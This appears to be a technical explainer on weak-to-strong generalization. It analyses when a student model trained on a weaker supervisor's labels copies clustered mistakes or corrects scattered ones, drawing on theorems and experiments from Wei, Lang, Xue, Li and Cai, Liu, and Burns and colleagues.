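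On the ring with the island, the student can label the two pieces separately without any inconsistency. It fits the supervisor most closely by giving each piece the label the supervisor gave most of its inputs. That label is wrong for the island, and no increase in λ changes this.

Consistency can even make the student worse than its supervisor. Suppose 30 of 100 inputs form the island, and the supervisor mislabels 20 of those 30 and nothing else. A perfectly consistent student must give all 30 the same label, so it fits the weak labels best by getting all 30 wrong. Its error is 30%, against the supervisor's 20%. If the supervisor had mislabelled only 10 of the 30, the same training would have corrected all 10. The weak labels on the island split 20 to 10 in both cases, so the training data don't distinguish the two cases without the island's true class.

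Wei and colleagues point out that a student could amplify its supervisor's mistakes, and they require c above 3 partly to allow for the worst case. Their condition also rules out small islands. Suppose the supervisor mislabels at most a share ā of any class. An island containing ā or less of its class would not expand, because its neighbourhood would be no bigger than itself. A larger island contains sets of size ā whose neighbourhoods stay inside it, so it must hold at least c times ā of its class. Mistakes therefore fill less than a third of any island, and correct labels are always in the majority.

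The condition restricts how sets grow but doesn't limit how closely the mistakes lie together, so it allows a cluster without a gap around it. Whether clustered mistakes can be corrected under the theorem depends on how much of the class lies just outside them.

### A tenth of a round cloud

This is easy to calculate in Wei and colleagues' Gaussian example, where each class is a round cloud of points. Suppose the supervisor mislabels every point that lies more than 1.28 standard deviations from the centre in one particular direction. These points make up 10% of the class and occupy a half-space, the region on one side of a flat cut, with no gap between them and the rest of the class.

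If neighbourhoods reach a distance t, measured in standard deviations along one direction, the neighbourhood of the mistakes extends the cut towards the centre by t. Its share of the class is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.10) + t)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28. With t = 0.5, the cut moves to −0.78 and the neighbourhood holds about 0.217 of the class. With t = 0.1, it moves only to −1.18 and the neighbourhood holds about 0.119.

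The half-space matters because it is the worst possible shape. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a mathematical result that Wei and colleagues use in their proof, no other set with the same share of the cloud has a smaller neighbourhood. Smaller half-spaces grow by larger factors, so the growth of this one gives the best c that holds for every set up to a tenth of the class. Combining that with their theorem, and assuming perfect separation from other classes, gives:

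| Reach t | Share of class in the neighbourhood | Growth factor | Limit on the student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 1.2 | theorem does not apply |
| 0.5 | 0.217 | 2.2 | theorem does not apply |
| 1 | 0.389 | 3.9 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.957 | 9.6 | 2.3% |

The paper's examples use reaches of 1 and 3, and in both cases the theorem guarantees correction of a supervisor whose mistakes all lie together. The growth factor exceeds 3 only when the reach is above about 0.76.

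The theorem no longer applies at shorter reaches, but the student's prospects there differ widely. The imitator is inconsistent on 18% of the class at a reach of 0.5 and on 3.5% at a reach of 0.1. Under the penalised objective from the ring, the truthful student beats it once λ exceeds about 0.56 in the first case and about 2.9 in the second. A modest penalty is therefore enough to favour the truthful student at a reach of 0.5. The case at 0.1 is much like the row, with a thin boundary that adds little to the imitator's penalty.

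The two theorems can also give different results for the same mistakes. At a reach of 1, Wei and colleagues' theorem guarantees correction. But an imitator would be right and consistent on about 68% of the correctly labelled points, more than the 60% that Lang and colleagues' theorem allows at this error rate. If the imitator is an available student, Lang and colleagues' expansion condition fails. The results differ because only Wei and colleagues' theorem includes a penalty on inconsistency in training.

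Spreading the same 10% of mistakes over the cloud removes the difficulty. Suppose the supervisor mislabels stripes 0.05 standard deviations wide, one every 0.5. With a reach of 0.5, every point in the class then has a mistake in its neighbourhood. Even a reach of 0.1 takes in about half the class, compared with 12% for the half-space.

A thin boundary can also come from the shape of the class. If a class consisted of two large groups of inputs joined by a narrow bridge, mistakes filling one group would have few correctly labelled neighbours, even though chains of neighbours would connect all the inputs. Wei and colleagues link expansion to the Cheeger constant h, which measures a distribution's narrowest bottleneck. They note that c is at least exp(h × r) for neighbourhoods of reach r. A narrower bottleneck makes h smaller, so neighbourhoods have to reach further for the same guarantee.

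Few studies have measured how thick the boundary is in real data. Wei and colleagues made one estimate using pictures from an image generator, which let them search for neighbours that no finite dataset contains. They trained a classifier to sort the pictures into ten groups, such as dogs, cars and fungi, and it mislabelled about 6.3% of them. They then drew pictures at random and searched near each one for a mislabelled picture. They found one for 20% of the pictures, at a distance equivalent to changing each pixel by 0.024 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The mistakes' neighbourhood was therefore about 3.2 times the size of the mistakes themselves. A Gaussian half-space that started at the same size would grow by that factor at a reach of about 0.7.

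This is encouraging for images, but it tests only the set of all the mistakes, whereas the theorem concerns every small set. One group of mistakes could still be nearly isolated even if the full set looks well connected. The figure also depends on Wei and colleagues' judgement that pictures this far apart still look alike, since a larger distance would have produced a larger neighbourhood.

A common kind of supervisor produces the worst case, the half-space. A linear supervisor adds up an input's features with fixed weights and compares the sum with a cut-off. If its weights are slightly off, its mistakes within each class are all the inputs on the wrong side of the cut-off, which form a half-space. A linear student with the same features can copy these mistakes exactly by adopting the same weights and cut-off, without memorising individual inputs. The mistakes with the smallest neighbourhoods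 are therefore also the easiest for this student to copy, provided its representation contains the direction along which the supervisor went wrong.

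## What makes mistakes look coherent to a particular student?

Whether two inputs are neighbours depends on the student's representation, so the same wrong labels can be scattered for one student and clustered for another. Suppose 100 positive film reviews cover ten genres and praise the film in ten ways, with one review for each combination. The supervisor mislabels all 20 reviews of horror and monster films, in which reviewers often use the word "horrible", and labels the other 80 correctly.

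If a student's representation encodes only the kind of praise, two reviews are neighbours when they praise the film in the same way. Each mislabelled review then has nine neighbours, eight of them correctly labelled, so a neighbourhood vote corrects all 20 mistakes.

A second student's representation encodes everything the first does, plus the genre, which is the one feature that identifies the supervisor's mistakes. Two reviews are now neighbours if they share either the genre or the kind of praise. Each mislabelled review therefore has nine additional neighbours from its own genre, all mislabelled. Counting the review's own label, the wrong answer wins by 11 votes to 8, so the vote corrects none of the mistakes.

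### The part of the error a student inherits

A neighbourhood vote either corrects a mistake or copies it, whereas a student trained by regression can correct part of a mistake and copy the rest. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) derives a formula for how much the student copies.

In their analysis, the supervisor and the student each have a fixed representation. The supervisor fits a linear function of its representation to true labels, using least squares with a penalty on large weights. It then labels n new inputs, and the student fits a linear function of its own representation to those labels in the same way. Xue and colleagues compare this student with the same model trained on the true labels of the same inputs. The average squared difference between the two models' predictions on new data is

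gap ≈ (1/n) × ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²

and the approximation becomes exact as the samples grow. The symbols mean:

- y is the list of true labels for the student's n training inputs.
- P_w takes a list of labels and keeps the part that the supervisor's main features can express.
- I leaves a list unchanged, so (I − P_w)y is the part of the true labels that the supervisor cannot express. This is its error on those inputs.
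- P_s keeps the part of a list that the student's main features can express.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries.

The main features are the part of a representation whose statistics can be estimated reliably from a sample of this size. The rest can include many faint features that act like random noise. The analysis assumes conditions under which these features have almost no effect on predictions for new inputs.

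A model can express a pattern of labels to a greater or lesser degree. Both P_w and P_s have the form K(K + ρI)⁻¹, where K is a table of similarities that holds, for each pair of training inputs, the inner product of their main features divided by n. The number ρ combines the penalty on large weights with a contribution from the faint features. If K multiplies a pattern of labels by κ, then P multiplies it by κ/(κ + ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a pattern with κ = 0.9 keeps 90% of its size and a pattern with κ = 0.01 keeps about 9%. The patterns that keep most of their size are broadly those that give similar labels to inputs with high similarity in K, which is why this formula describes the same thing as neighbourhoods.

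The gap nearly equals the student's error if the model would be almost perfect after training on true labels. Otherwise, the square root of the student's error is at most the square root of the gap plus the square root of the model's error after training on true labels.

### One error copied, another filtered out

Xue and colleagues illustrate the formula with a small example. The true label y is a number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's main feature mixes y with an unrelated quantity z from the same distribution. With one choice of their parameters, the mixture is

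v = √0.6 × y + √0.4 × z

The supervisor's best estimate of y is √0.6 × v, or about 0.6y + 0.49z. Subtracting this estimate from y leaves 0.4y − 0.49z, so the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

The student's main feature is y itself, so it has to fit the weak labels, 0.6y + 0.49z, with a multiple of y. Because z is unrelated to y, the best multiple is 0.6. The student therefore predicts 0.6y, with an error of 0.16. It has copied the 0.4y component of the supervisor's error and filtered out the z component.

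Inputs with nearly the same y are neighbours for this student. Where y is close to 1, the weak labels vary around 0.6 depending on z. Averaging over neighbours removes this variation but leaves the shortfall of 0.4, because all the neighbours share it.

Suppose the student's main features include z as well as y. Xue and colleagues do not work through this case, but their formula covers it. The student can fit the weak labels exactly, so it reproduces the supervisor's full error of 0.40. It would still be almost perfect if trained on true labels.

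The contrast is sharper if the task is only to decide whether y is positive. The supervisor is wrong whenever v and y have opposite signs, which happens for about 22% of inputs. The first student predicts 0.6y, which always has the right sign, so it makes no mistakes. The second student makes the same mistakes as the supervisor. On a plot of y against z, these mistakes fill two wedges of about 39 degrees each. On a plot of y alone, they are spread along the line and are a minority at every value of y except zero.

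In the full version of the example, the student has so many faint random features that it reproduces the supervisor's labels on its training inputs almost perfectly, including the part due to z. On new inputs the faint features take different values, so only 0.6y carries over, and the student corrects the supervisor even though it copied the mistakes in training. Xue and colleagues point out that the neighbourhood argument of Lang and colleagues does not cover such cases, because it depends on the student not fitting the mistakes.

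### A floor plus the error that gets through

Li and Cai prove an exact identity for a student with unlimited weakly labelled data. The student's learning rule picks, from all the functions it can represent, the one closest to the weak labels in squared error. In geometric terms this is a projection, and it splits the supervisor's error into two parts. The student can represent the first part. The second is uncorrelated with everything the student can represent. Writing the average squares of these parts as "transmitted" and "filtered",

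supervisor's error = transmitted + filtered

student's error = floor + transmitted

The floor is the error the same student would have after training on true labels. Subtracting the equations shows that the student does better than its supervisor exactly when the filtered part is larger than the floor. In the example with y and z, the floor is zero, the transmitted part is 0.16 and the filtered part is 0.24. Adding z to the student's features moves all 0.40 into the transmitted part.

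The identity explains why the supervisors' error of 5 led to a student error of 3 in one of Li and Cai's two worlds and 6 in the other. Functions there can vary in only two directions, and the student can represent one of them. The supervisors' error is 4 in one direction and 1 in the other. The student inherits only the error in the direction it can represent, which is 1 in the first world and 4 in the second. Adding the floor of 2 gives 3 and 6.

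With a supervisor error of 5 and a floor of 2, the student's error can be anywhere from 2 to 7, depending on how much of the supervisor's error the student can represent. A more accurate supervisor can therefore produce a worse student. If the supervisor's error is 4 and the student can represent all of it, the student's error is 6, compared with 2 if the supervisor's error is 5 and the student can represent none of it.

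Li and Cai simulated a set of supervisors and measured how well a supervisor's accuracy predicted its value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. They leave open whether real supervisors behave like this. Measuring the split would also require some true labels.

The identity holds in this simple form only when the learning rule is a projection. Other linear rules need a third term, and under them a mistaken supervisor can produce a more accurate student than a perfect supervisor would. Suppose the penalty on large weights makes the student predict half of whatever label it receives, and the true value is 1. A perfect supervisor gives the label 1, so the student predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. If the supervisor gives the label 2, the student predicts 1, which is correct, because the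 supervisor's mistake cancels the student's tendency to predict too low.

### Mistakes that depend on the background

Both formulas take the supervisor's errors as given and assume the student trains on typical data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what happens when the mix of inputs changes. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but does not determine the label. For example, cows in a set of photographs may usually stand on pasture and camels in desert. Photographs with the usual background form the majority group, and photographs of cows in desert or camels on pasture form the minority group.

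The minority fraction matters both in the labelled data that the supervisor trained on, where it is m_ℓ, and in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student, where it is m_u. Each value lies between 0 and one half, and at one half the two groups are the same size.

Liu and colleagues analyse linear regression in which the label depends only on core features, such as the animal itself. The supervisor's representation contains the core features and their products with background features. The student's representation has the same form but may encode the background differently. Both can represent the true function exactly, so the supervisor's mistakes come entirely from learning from a limited number of noisy labels.

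The formulas are simple if the supervisor has one background feature, the student's background feature is unrelated to it, and the test data contain equal numbers from each group. Apart from a common factor, the errors are

supervisor: 2 + (0.5 − m_ℓ)² × D

student: 1 + (m_u − m_ℓ)² × D + a term that shrinks to zero as unlabelled data increase

where D is the squared distance between the two groups in the supervisor's background feature, divided by that feature's variance. The number of unlabelled inputs affects only the last term, so no amount of unlabelled data removes the penalty for a difference between m_u and m_ℓ. The table shows the errors with unlimited unlabelled data when m_ℓ = 0.4 and D = 20:

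| m_u | Supervisor | Student with an unrelated background feature | Student with the supervisor's background feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.45 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The last column shows an imitator, a student that encodes the background exactly as the supervisor does. This student inherits all of the supervisor's error, whatever the mix of unlabelled data. For the student with an unrelated feature, the gain disappears at m_u = 0.1 once D exceeds 12.5.

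The penalty arises because one part of the supervisor's error depends only on the core features and another also depends on the background. Least squares fits both parts together, so they tend to offset each other at the average background of the labelled data. A student that does not encode the background feature can learn only its average effect over the unlabelled data. If the labelled and unlabelled data have the same average background, the two parts still offset each other and the student drops the variation around that average. If the averages differ, the student learns a fixed error that applies to every input, and more unlabelled data only makes it learn that error more precisely.

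The point at which the student becomes worse than its supervisor, however, depends on a simplification. The formulas give the background feature the same variance for every mix of the groups, but mixing two well-separated groups adds variance from the distance between them. Repeating the calculation for m_u = 0.1 with this variance included, and with no difference between the groups in the student's own background feature, gives about 2.1 for the supervisor and 1.3 for the student. The mismatch still makes the student less accurate, but not worse than its supervisor. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than the point at which correction fails.

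Liu and colleagues tested the direction on four image datasets, including bird photographs with land or water backgrounds and a set of cats and dogs in indoor or outdoor scenes. From five pretrained image models they formed ten supervisor–student pairs. They kept each model's representation fixed and trained only the final classification layer. The gain is the student's accuracy on balanced test data minus the supervisor's. Adding up their counts across datasets gives:

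| Supervisor's labelled data | Minority fraction of the unlabelled data | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Rises from 0 towards one half | Gain grew in 36 of 40 cases | Gain grew in 29 of 30 cases |
| Imbalanced, 0–5% minority | Rises from the same level to one half | Gain shrank in 32 of 40 cases | Gain shrank in 22 of 30 cases |

One dataset has no well-defined worst group, so the last column covers three datasets.

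The second row is more surprising, because balancing the data is a common remedy for spurious correlations, but here a more balanced set of unlabelled images usually made the student less accurate. The supervisor and the test data stayed the same, so a supervisor that had learned from few minority examples was probably labelling many more of them. The counts show whether the student's gain over its supervisor grew or shrank, not whether the student fell behind. When the unlabelled data had the same imbalance as the labelled data, the average gain was positive on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues also found that retraining the student on its most confident examples usually helped.

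### Inputs that link mistakes to correct labels

A photograph of a camel in the desert is an overlap input in the sense of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. It contains both an easy pattern that the supervisor can use (the sand) and a hard pattern that only the student can use (the animal's shape). A student that learns the shape from such photographs may then recognise a camel on pasture, where the supervisor gets it wrong.

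The paper assumes that the supervisor makes few mistakes on inputs with the easy pattern and many on inputs with only the hard pattern, such as the camel on pasture. Labels for these hard-only inputs are too unreliable to teach the hard pattern. The student has to learn it from the overlap inputs, so the number of overlap inputs, not the size of the whole training set, limits how well the student can learn it.

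The paper's theorem adapts the expansion condition of Lang and colleagues. It requires the correctly labelled overlap inputs to have enough neighbours among the mislabelled hard-only inputs, with c again comparing two shares. If the student is consistent on the correctly labelled overlap inputs and agrees with the supervisor on them, the bound for the hard-only inputs of a class is

student's error ≤ disagreement + supervisor's error × (1 − 2c)

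Suppose the supervisor mislabels 40% of the hard-only inputs and the student disagrees with it on 40% of them, as a perfect student would. With c = 0.8, the student's error is at most 16%. With c = 0.5, the limit is 40%, the same as the supervisor's error rate, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. With no links, c is zero and the limit is 80%.

The hard-only mistakes are clustered in the sense that a single missing pattern explains them all. Overlap inputs link that cluster to the correct labels, but only in a representation that encodes the hard pattern. If the student encoded the background but not the animal's shape, the camel in the desert and the camel on pasture would not be neighbours.

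A student may need more than a few overlap inputs to learn the hard pattern. In a synthetic experiment in the paper, a student with very few of them struggled to learn it and could even get worse at the easy pattern. As the share of overlap inputs grew, the student improved greatly, and its accuracy eventually approached that of a student trained on true labels.

Real datasets have no labels showing which inputs overlap, so the paper proposes a way to find them. The method first sets aside the inputs on which the supervisor has low confidence, since these probably lack the easy pattern. From the rest, it selects inputs whose representations have a large inner product with the representation of an input that was set aside. The method depends on the supervisor being less confident where it is wrong. If the supervisor confidently mislabelled camels on pasture, the method would put them in the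 wrong group.

### From linear students to fine-tuned networks

The formulas for inherited error assume that the representation stays fixed during training. This is exactly true when developers train only a linear layer on top of a pretrained model, which is common. Xue and colleagues argue that it is also a reasonable approximation when developers fine-tune a whole language model. According to earlier research they cite, fine-tuning behaves largely like fitting a linear function to features derived from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in each parameter.

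They tested how far this holds with a measure that needs no true labels, the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch any list of labels. A larger value means that the student can express more of what the supervisor cannot. In each experiment they kept one student and varied its supervisors:

- 150 small models supervised a larger one on predicting properties of molecules.
- 22 language models that turn text into lists of numbers supervised a stronger model of the same kind on moral judgements.
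- 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension.

Xue and colleagues trained only the final layer in the first two experiments but fine-tuned all of Qwen-7B in the third. The student's error correlated strongly with the measure in all three. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, the measure still predicted the student's error well, while the size of the supervisor's internal activations predicted it poorly.

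The third experiment is the best evidence that the linear account applies beyond linear students, but it supports only part of that account. A fully fine-tuned model has no fixed representation, so Xue and colleagues used the pretrained model's activations instead. They also had to choose how many features to count as main ones and how strong a penalty to assume. The result shows that the measure can rank supervisors for a given student, but not that the student copied the mistakes it could express and corrected the others. A supervisor whose features cover more of the student's is also likely to be more accurate, which could produce part of the correlation.

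The measure can also be too pessimistic about a particular set of labels, because it allows for the worst possible ones. In the example with y and z, its upper bound on the gap is 0.40, no better than the supervisor's own error, although the actual gap is 0.16.

The other results have been tested less. Li and Cai ran only synthetic experiments, and their identities apply to fine-tuning only where the linear approximation is accurate. Even a linear student falls outside their analysis if its penalty or stopping time is adjusted separately for each set of labels. Liu and colleagues kept the image models' representations fixed.

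During full fine-tuning, a network can change which inputs it treats as similar. In the film review example, genre might play almost no part in the student's initial representation, so the 20 mistakes would be scattered. But genre predicts the weak labels better than the kind of praise does, so training may strengthen genre's influence, and the mistakes could become a cluster. Longer training can also undo correction in the nonlinear networks that Oh and colleagues analysed. A student's representation before fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to which mistakes it ends up copying.

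## Do students in experiments copy clustered mistakes and correct scattered ones?

Researchers can find out which mistakes a trained student copies by planting the mistakes themselves. They keep the share of wrong labels fixed, change which inputs get them, and train the same student each time. Burns and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind for weak-to-strong learning in 2023 to check their hypothesis that a student's gain depends heavily on how easy the supervisor's errors are to imitate.

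### A supervisor the student can copy exactly

The simplest test used SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k numbers. It trained on 10,000 questions with true labels and then labelled about 13,000 others. The student was a linear classifier that used more of the same list.

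The student can always reproduce such a supervisor by copying its weights for the first k numbers and setting the other weights to zero. The weak labels depend only on those k numbers, so training does little to make the student use the rest.

Burns and colleagues saw no substantial improvement over the supervisor. The student agreed with the supervisor on a much larger share of test questions than the supervisor got right, so it must have copied many of the mistakes. They say agreement still fell short of 100% probably because the training data were finite and training included a light penalty on large weights.

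Within one class, a linear supervisor's mistakes form a half-space, the shape with the smallest neighbourhood for its size in a round cloud of points. This test is therefore close to the worst case for the neighbourhood argument, and the student copied the mistakes, as one would expect from the argument.

For the opposite extreme, Burns and colleagues flipped some of the true labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the earlier supervisors. A student trained on these labels was substantially more accurate than the labels. There were as many mistakes as before, but whether a label was wrong did not depend on the question.

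They then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping varying shares of the labels from the supervisor that saw the first 300 numbers. They trained a student that saw the whole list on these labels, and its accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. The student had removed the scattered errors and kept the systematic ones.

This result makes any performance gap recovered (PGR) harder to interpret. Suppose the 300-number supervisor is right on 75% of questions and a random 20% of its labels are flipped. The student's training labels are then right 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). A student that undoes every flip but copies every one of the supervisor's systematic mistakes is right 75% of the time. If the ceiling is 85%, its PGR is 50%. A supervisor that learned from a limited sample probably makes both kinds of error, so a PGR of 50% alone does not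 show that a student corrected any systematic mistakes.

Adding scattered errors to the labels does not help students correct the systematic ones either. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the labels of natural weak models, the students reproduced the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but were no more accurate.

### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

The linear tests cover two extremes. For each of their language datasets, Burns and colleagues also built several sets of weak labels with the same error rate as a particular weak model. One set came from the weak model itself. For the other five they started from the true labels and flipped a chosen subset. The last column of the table follows from how they built the sets:

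| Label set | Inputs with a wrong label | What a student has to do to copy the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Those the weak model gets wrong | Predict the weak model's confusions |
| Random | Chosen at random | Memorise individual inputs |
| Longest prompts | The longest, counted in characters | Notice length and reverse the answer |
| Shortest prompts | The shortest, counted in characters | Notice length and reverse the answer |
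| Strong model unsure | Those on which the ceiling model (the student's model trained on true labels) is least confident | Notice borderline cases and reverse the answer |
| Strong model confidently right | Those on which the ceiling model is most confidently correct | Notice clear-cut cases and reverse the answer |

The six label sets were equally accurate, but the students' PGR varied widely between them. With labels from a weak model, the student often generalized well early in training and then learned the weak model's errors. When the longest prompts were mislabelled, it picked up the errors much faster. With random flips, it often kept improving throughout training, because it learned the signal in the labels and never modelled the errors.

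A student that answers correctly early in training and copies the mistake later has learned the true pattern first. Its representation did not prevent it from copying the mistake, since it eventually did so. Whether researchers see systematic errors corrected can therefore depend on when they stop training.

The five constructed sets are also harsher than real supervisors' labels in one respect. Suppose a small model answers the easiest 40% of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest. Its error rate is 30%, and half of its guesses are right. Flipping the labels of the hardest 30% of the questions gives the same error rate but leaves no correct labels in that region. A student that copies such planted errors might still correct some of the errors a real supervisor makes in the same region.

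Burns and colleagues caution that it is trivial to pick errors from which a student generalizes well, such as random noise, but that these errors look nothing like the ones people would make when supervising a system more capable than themselves.

### Putting the supervisor's answer in the question

In the main experiments, a student could imitate the supervisor only by predicting its answers. Burns and colleagues removed this difficulty by adding a sentence to every prompt, which presented the weak label as somebody's opinion and asked the student what it thought. The questions and the weak labels, including the mistakes, did not change.

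The students' average PGR was 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With a training term that rewards confident disagreement with the supervisor, it was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

The student's ability to correct errors on the original tasks had evidently depended on not having easy access to the supervisor's answer. Here the supervisor was no less accurate and the student no less capable, and the only change was an input feature that identified the weak label.

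Expansion fails completely if two prompts are neighbours only when they contain the same opinion, as it does with the two-word rule and a student that counts words. If neighbours are instead questions with similar content, whatever the opinion, mistakes are still linked to correct labels. But a student that repeats the prompt's opinion is then inconsistent across those links, and plain training doesn't penalise this.

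The test is deliberately extreme, because no real supervisor writes its answer into the input. A milder form of the problem could arise whenever the student can predict the supervisor's answer from the input. Burns and colleagues expect this to be more of a problem with human supervisors, since language models train on what people write.

### Mistakes of natural supervisors

Planted errors show what a student can copy. How much it copies from an ordinary weak model has to come from comparing the two models' answers. With two possible answers, the share of inputs on which the student repeats a mistake is

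copied mistakes = (supervisor's error + student's error − disagreement) / 2

A copied mistake counts once in each model's error and never in their disagreement. A mistake made by only one model counts once in that model's error and once in the disagreement, so it cancels when the disagreement is subtracted from the sum of the two errors.

When Burns and colleagues trained students on the weak labels without any modification, students often agreed with the supervisor at a rate above the supervisor's accuracy, in every kind of task and for all model sizes. In those cases, disagreement was smaller than the supervisor's error, so by the formula, more than half of the student's errors were copied from the supervisor.

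The students also got worse during training, which is further evidence of copying. On reward modelling, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy against the true labels often rose at first and began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student has seen each example at most once by then, so it can't be memorising individual wrong labels. It must be learning a pattern in the mistakes that carries over to new inputs. Stopping each student at its most accurate point, which requires true labels, would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks.

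Reward modelling also had the poorest results. Its PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Burns and colleagues list the contrast between reward modelling and the language tasks among the open questions. One possible explanation is that weak models make more clustered errors when they judge chatbot replies, but nobody has shown this.

Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors, which suggests the opposite. They trained on the same objective as smaller students, without early stopping. The drop in agreement was largest on inputs where the supervisor was wrong, and it also appeared in cross-entropy loss, which takes the student's confidence into account, as well as in accuracy. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are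 limited.

The limit on data may be essential, since in the experiments of *Distillation Scaling Laws* a larger student matched its teacher once it had enough of the teacher's output. A representation that scatters a small model's errors could also explain the trend, because the errors would then be harder to fit without getting nearby correct answers wrong. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Size also did not help on chess puzzles, where PGR fell as the student grew and was close to zero with the smallest supervisors.

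A test on images shows that a student with a frozen representation can correct a natural supervisor. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were linear classifiers on top of DINO models, which had learned to represent images without any class labels. Burns and colleagues trained the students on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and tested them on 10,000 more:

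| | AlexNet | Student on AlexNet's labels | Same student on true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Larger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The SciQ students were also linear classifiers, and they corrected almost nothing, so the kind of classifier does not explain the difference. On SciQ, the supervisor's features were a subset of the student's. AlexNet's features came from a separate network with different training, so the student probably could not express many of AlexNet's confusions. The linear theory of inherited error predicts this difference, but the two tests differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

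*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also tests whether the similarity between supervisor and student predicts the gain, using 12 pairs of newer open models and 15 tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that gains depend on more than the supervisor's accuracy.

### When only the easy cases have good labels

Burns and colleagues consider difficulty a natural source of systematic error, because a weak supervisor is likely to be right on easy inputs and wrong on hard ones. They studied a milder version of the problem by leaving the hard inputs out of the training set instead of mislabelling them. All the remaining labels were correct, so any failure on hard inputs would show that training on correctly labelled easy inputs is not enough for a student to get hard ones right.

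For chess, they used the difficulty ratings that a puzzle website assigns from people's attempts. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated up to a threshold between 800 and 1,300 and tested them on puzzles rated above 2,000. The models did about as well on the hard puzzles as they had before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in the training set, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more.

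The language datasets have no such ratings, so Burns and colleagues called an example difficult if only large models consistently got it right. Training on harder examples generally raised test accuracy, even though every label was correct and the number of examples stayed the same. Still, large models trained only on easy examples often performed well.

In chess, then, correct labels influenced predictions only some distance beyond the labelled region. This is roughly what we would expect if the hard puzzles have few neighbours among the easy ones. However, the ratings measure what people find difficult, and they apply to a whole sequence of moves, while the models predicted only the first. They are therefore a poor guide to which puzzles a model's representation places close together.

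### Neighbours of mislabelled film reviews

None of these tests measured neighbourhoods, but Lang and colleagues did so for the two-word film-review rule. As their theory predicts, the student corrected the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, where the measured expansion factor c was 0.85, but not on positive reviews, where c was 0.50. How strongly this supports the theory depends on how they obtained the numbers.

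They generated a neighbour for each mislabelled review in two steps:

1. A paraphrasing model rewrote the review without using "horrible" or "incredible", repeating this until a separate classifier judged that the sentiment had not changed.
2. GPT-4 paraphrased a randomly chosen sentence of the result so that it contained the word that makes the rule answer correctly.

In one of their examples, a negative review calls watching the film "an incredible burden", which the rule labels positive. The first step changes this to "a burden" and the second to "a horrible burden", which the rule correctly labels negative. The classifier that checked the sentiment was trained on true labels but still misclassified about 11% of reviews.

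To approximate the worst-expanding set, Lang and colleagues trained five students, each on a random 80% of the reviews the rule had labelled. For each student, they took the set of correctly labelled reviews that the student also got right. They divided the share of mislabelled reviews whose generated neighbour fell into this set by the set's share of all correctly labelled reviews, and reported the lowest of the five ratios.

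The definition of c thus involves the student's own answers. If a student gives a mislabelled review and its neighbour the same label, the neighbour falls into the set exactly when the student has corrected the review. For a fairly consistent student, c should therefore come out close to the share of mistakes it corrects divided by the share of correct labels it keeps. The formula for copied mistakes makes it possible to check this with the published errors and disagreements:

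| Per 100 reviews of the class | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the rule | 11 | 33 |
| Mistakes the student copies | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Mistakes the student corrects | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| New mistakes the student adds | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| Share of mistakes corrected ÷ share of correct labels kept | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Measured c | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The last two rows are nearly equal. The figures are rough, because the published error and disagreement are each the worst of five runs and may come from different runs. But they suggest that the measured c is largely another measure of how much the student corrected. If so, a low c would accompany a lack of correction whatever the cause, and finding the two together does not show that poor expansion made the student fail.

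The table also shows that the student's failure on positive reviews did not come simply from copying the rule. The student overturned 29 of every 100 labels there, and slightly more than half of those changes were for the worse.

The student's error of 35% on positive reviews is also a worst case. Over the five runs, the student was right on an average of 69.1% of the positive reviews, against 67.1% for the rule, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs. On negative reviews it averaged 95.5%, against 89.5% for the rule, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Only about 6% of the 25,000 test reviews use one of the two words more often than the other, and only about a third of those are positive. That leaves around 500 positive reviews, so the two-point difference amounts to about ten reviews. Overall, the student clearly corrected the rule on negative reviews and did about as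 well as the rule on positive ones.

Lang and colleagues did not test whether clustering caused the low value, and the two classes differ in several other ways. The rule's error rate is three times as high on positive reviews as on negative ones, and it labels only half as many of them. Roughly 70% of its labels are negative, which could bias the student towards that answer in general. The student shows signs of this bias on reviews the rule had not labelled, where it was right on 85.8% of the negative ones and 74.9% of the positive ones.

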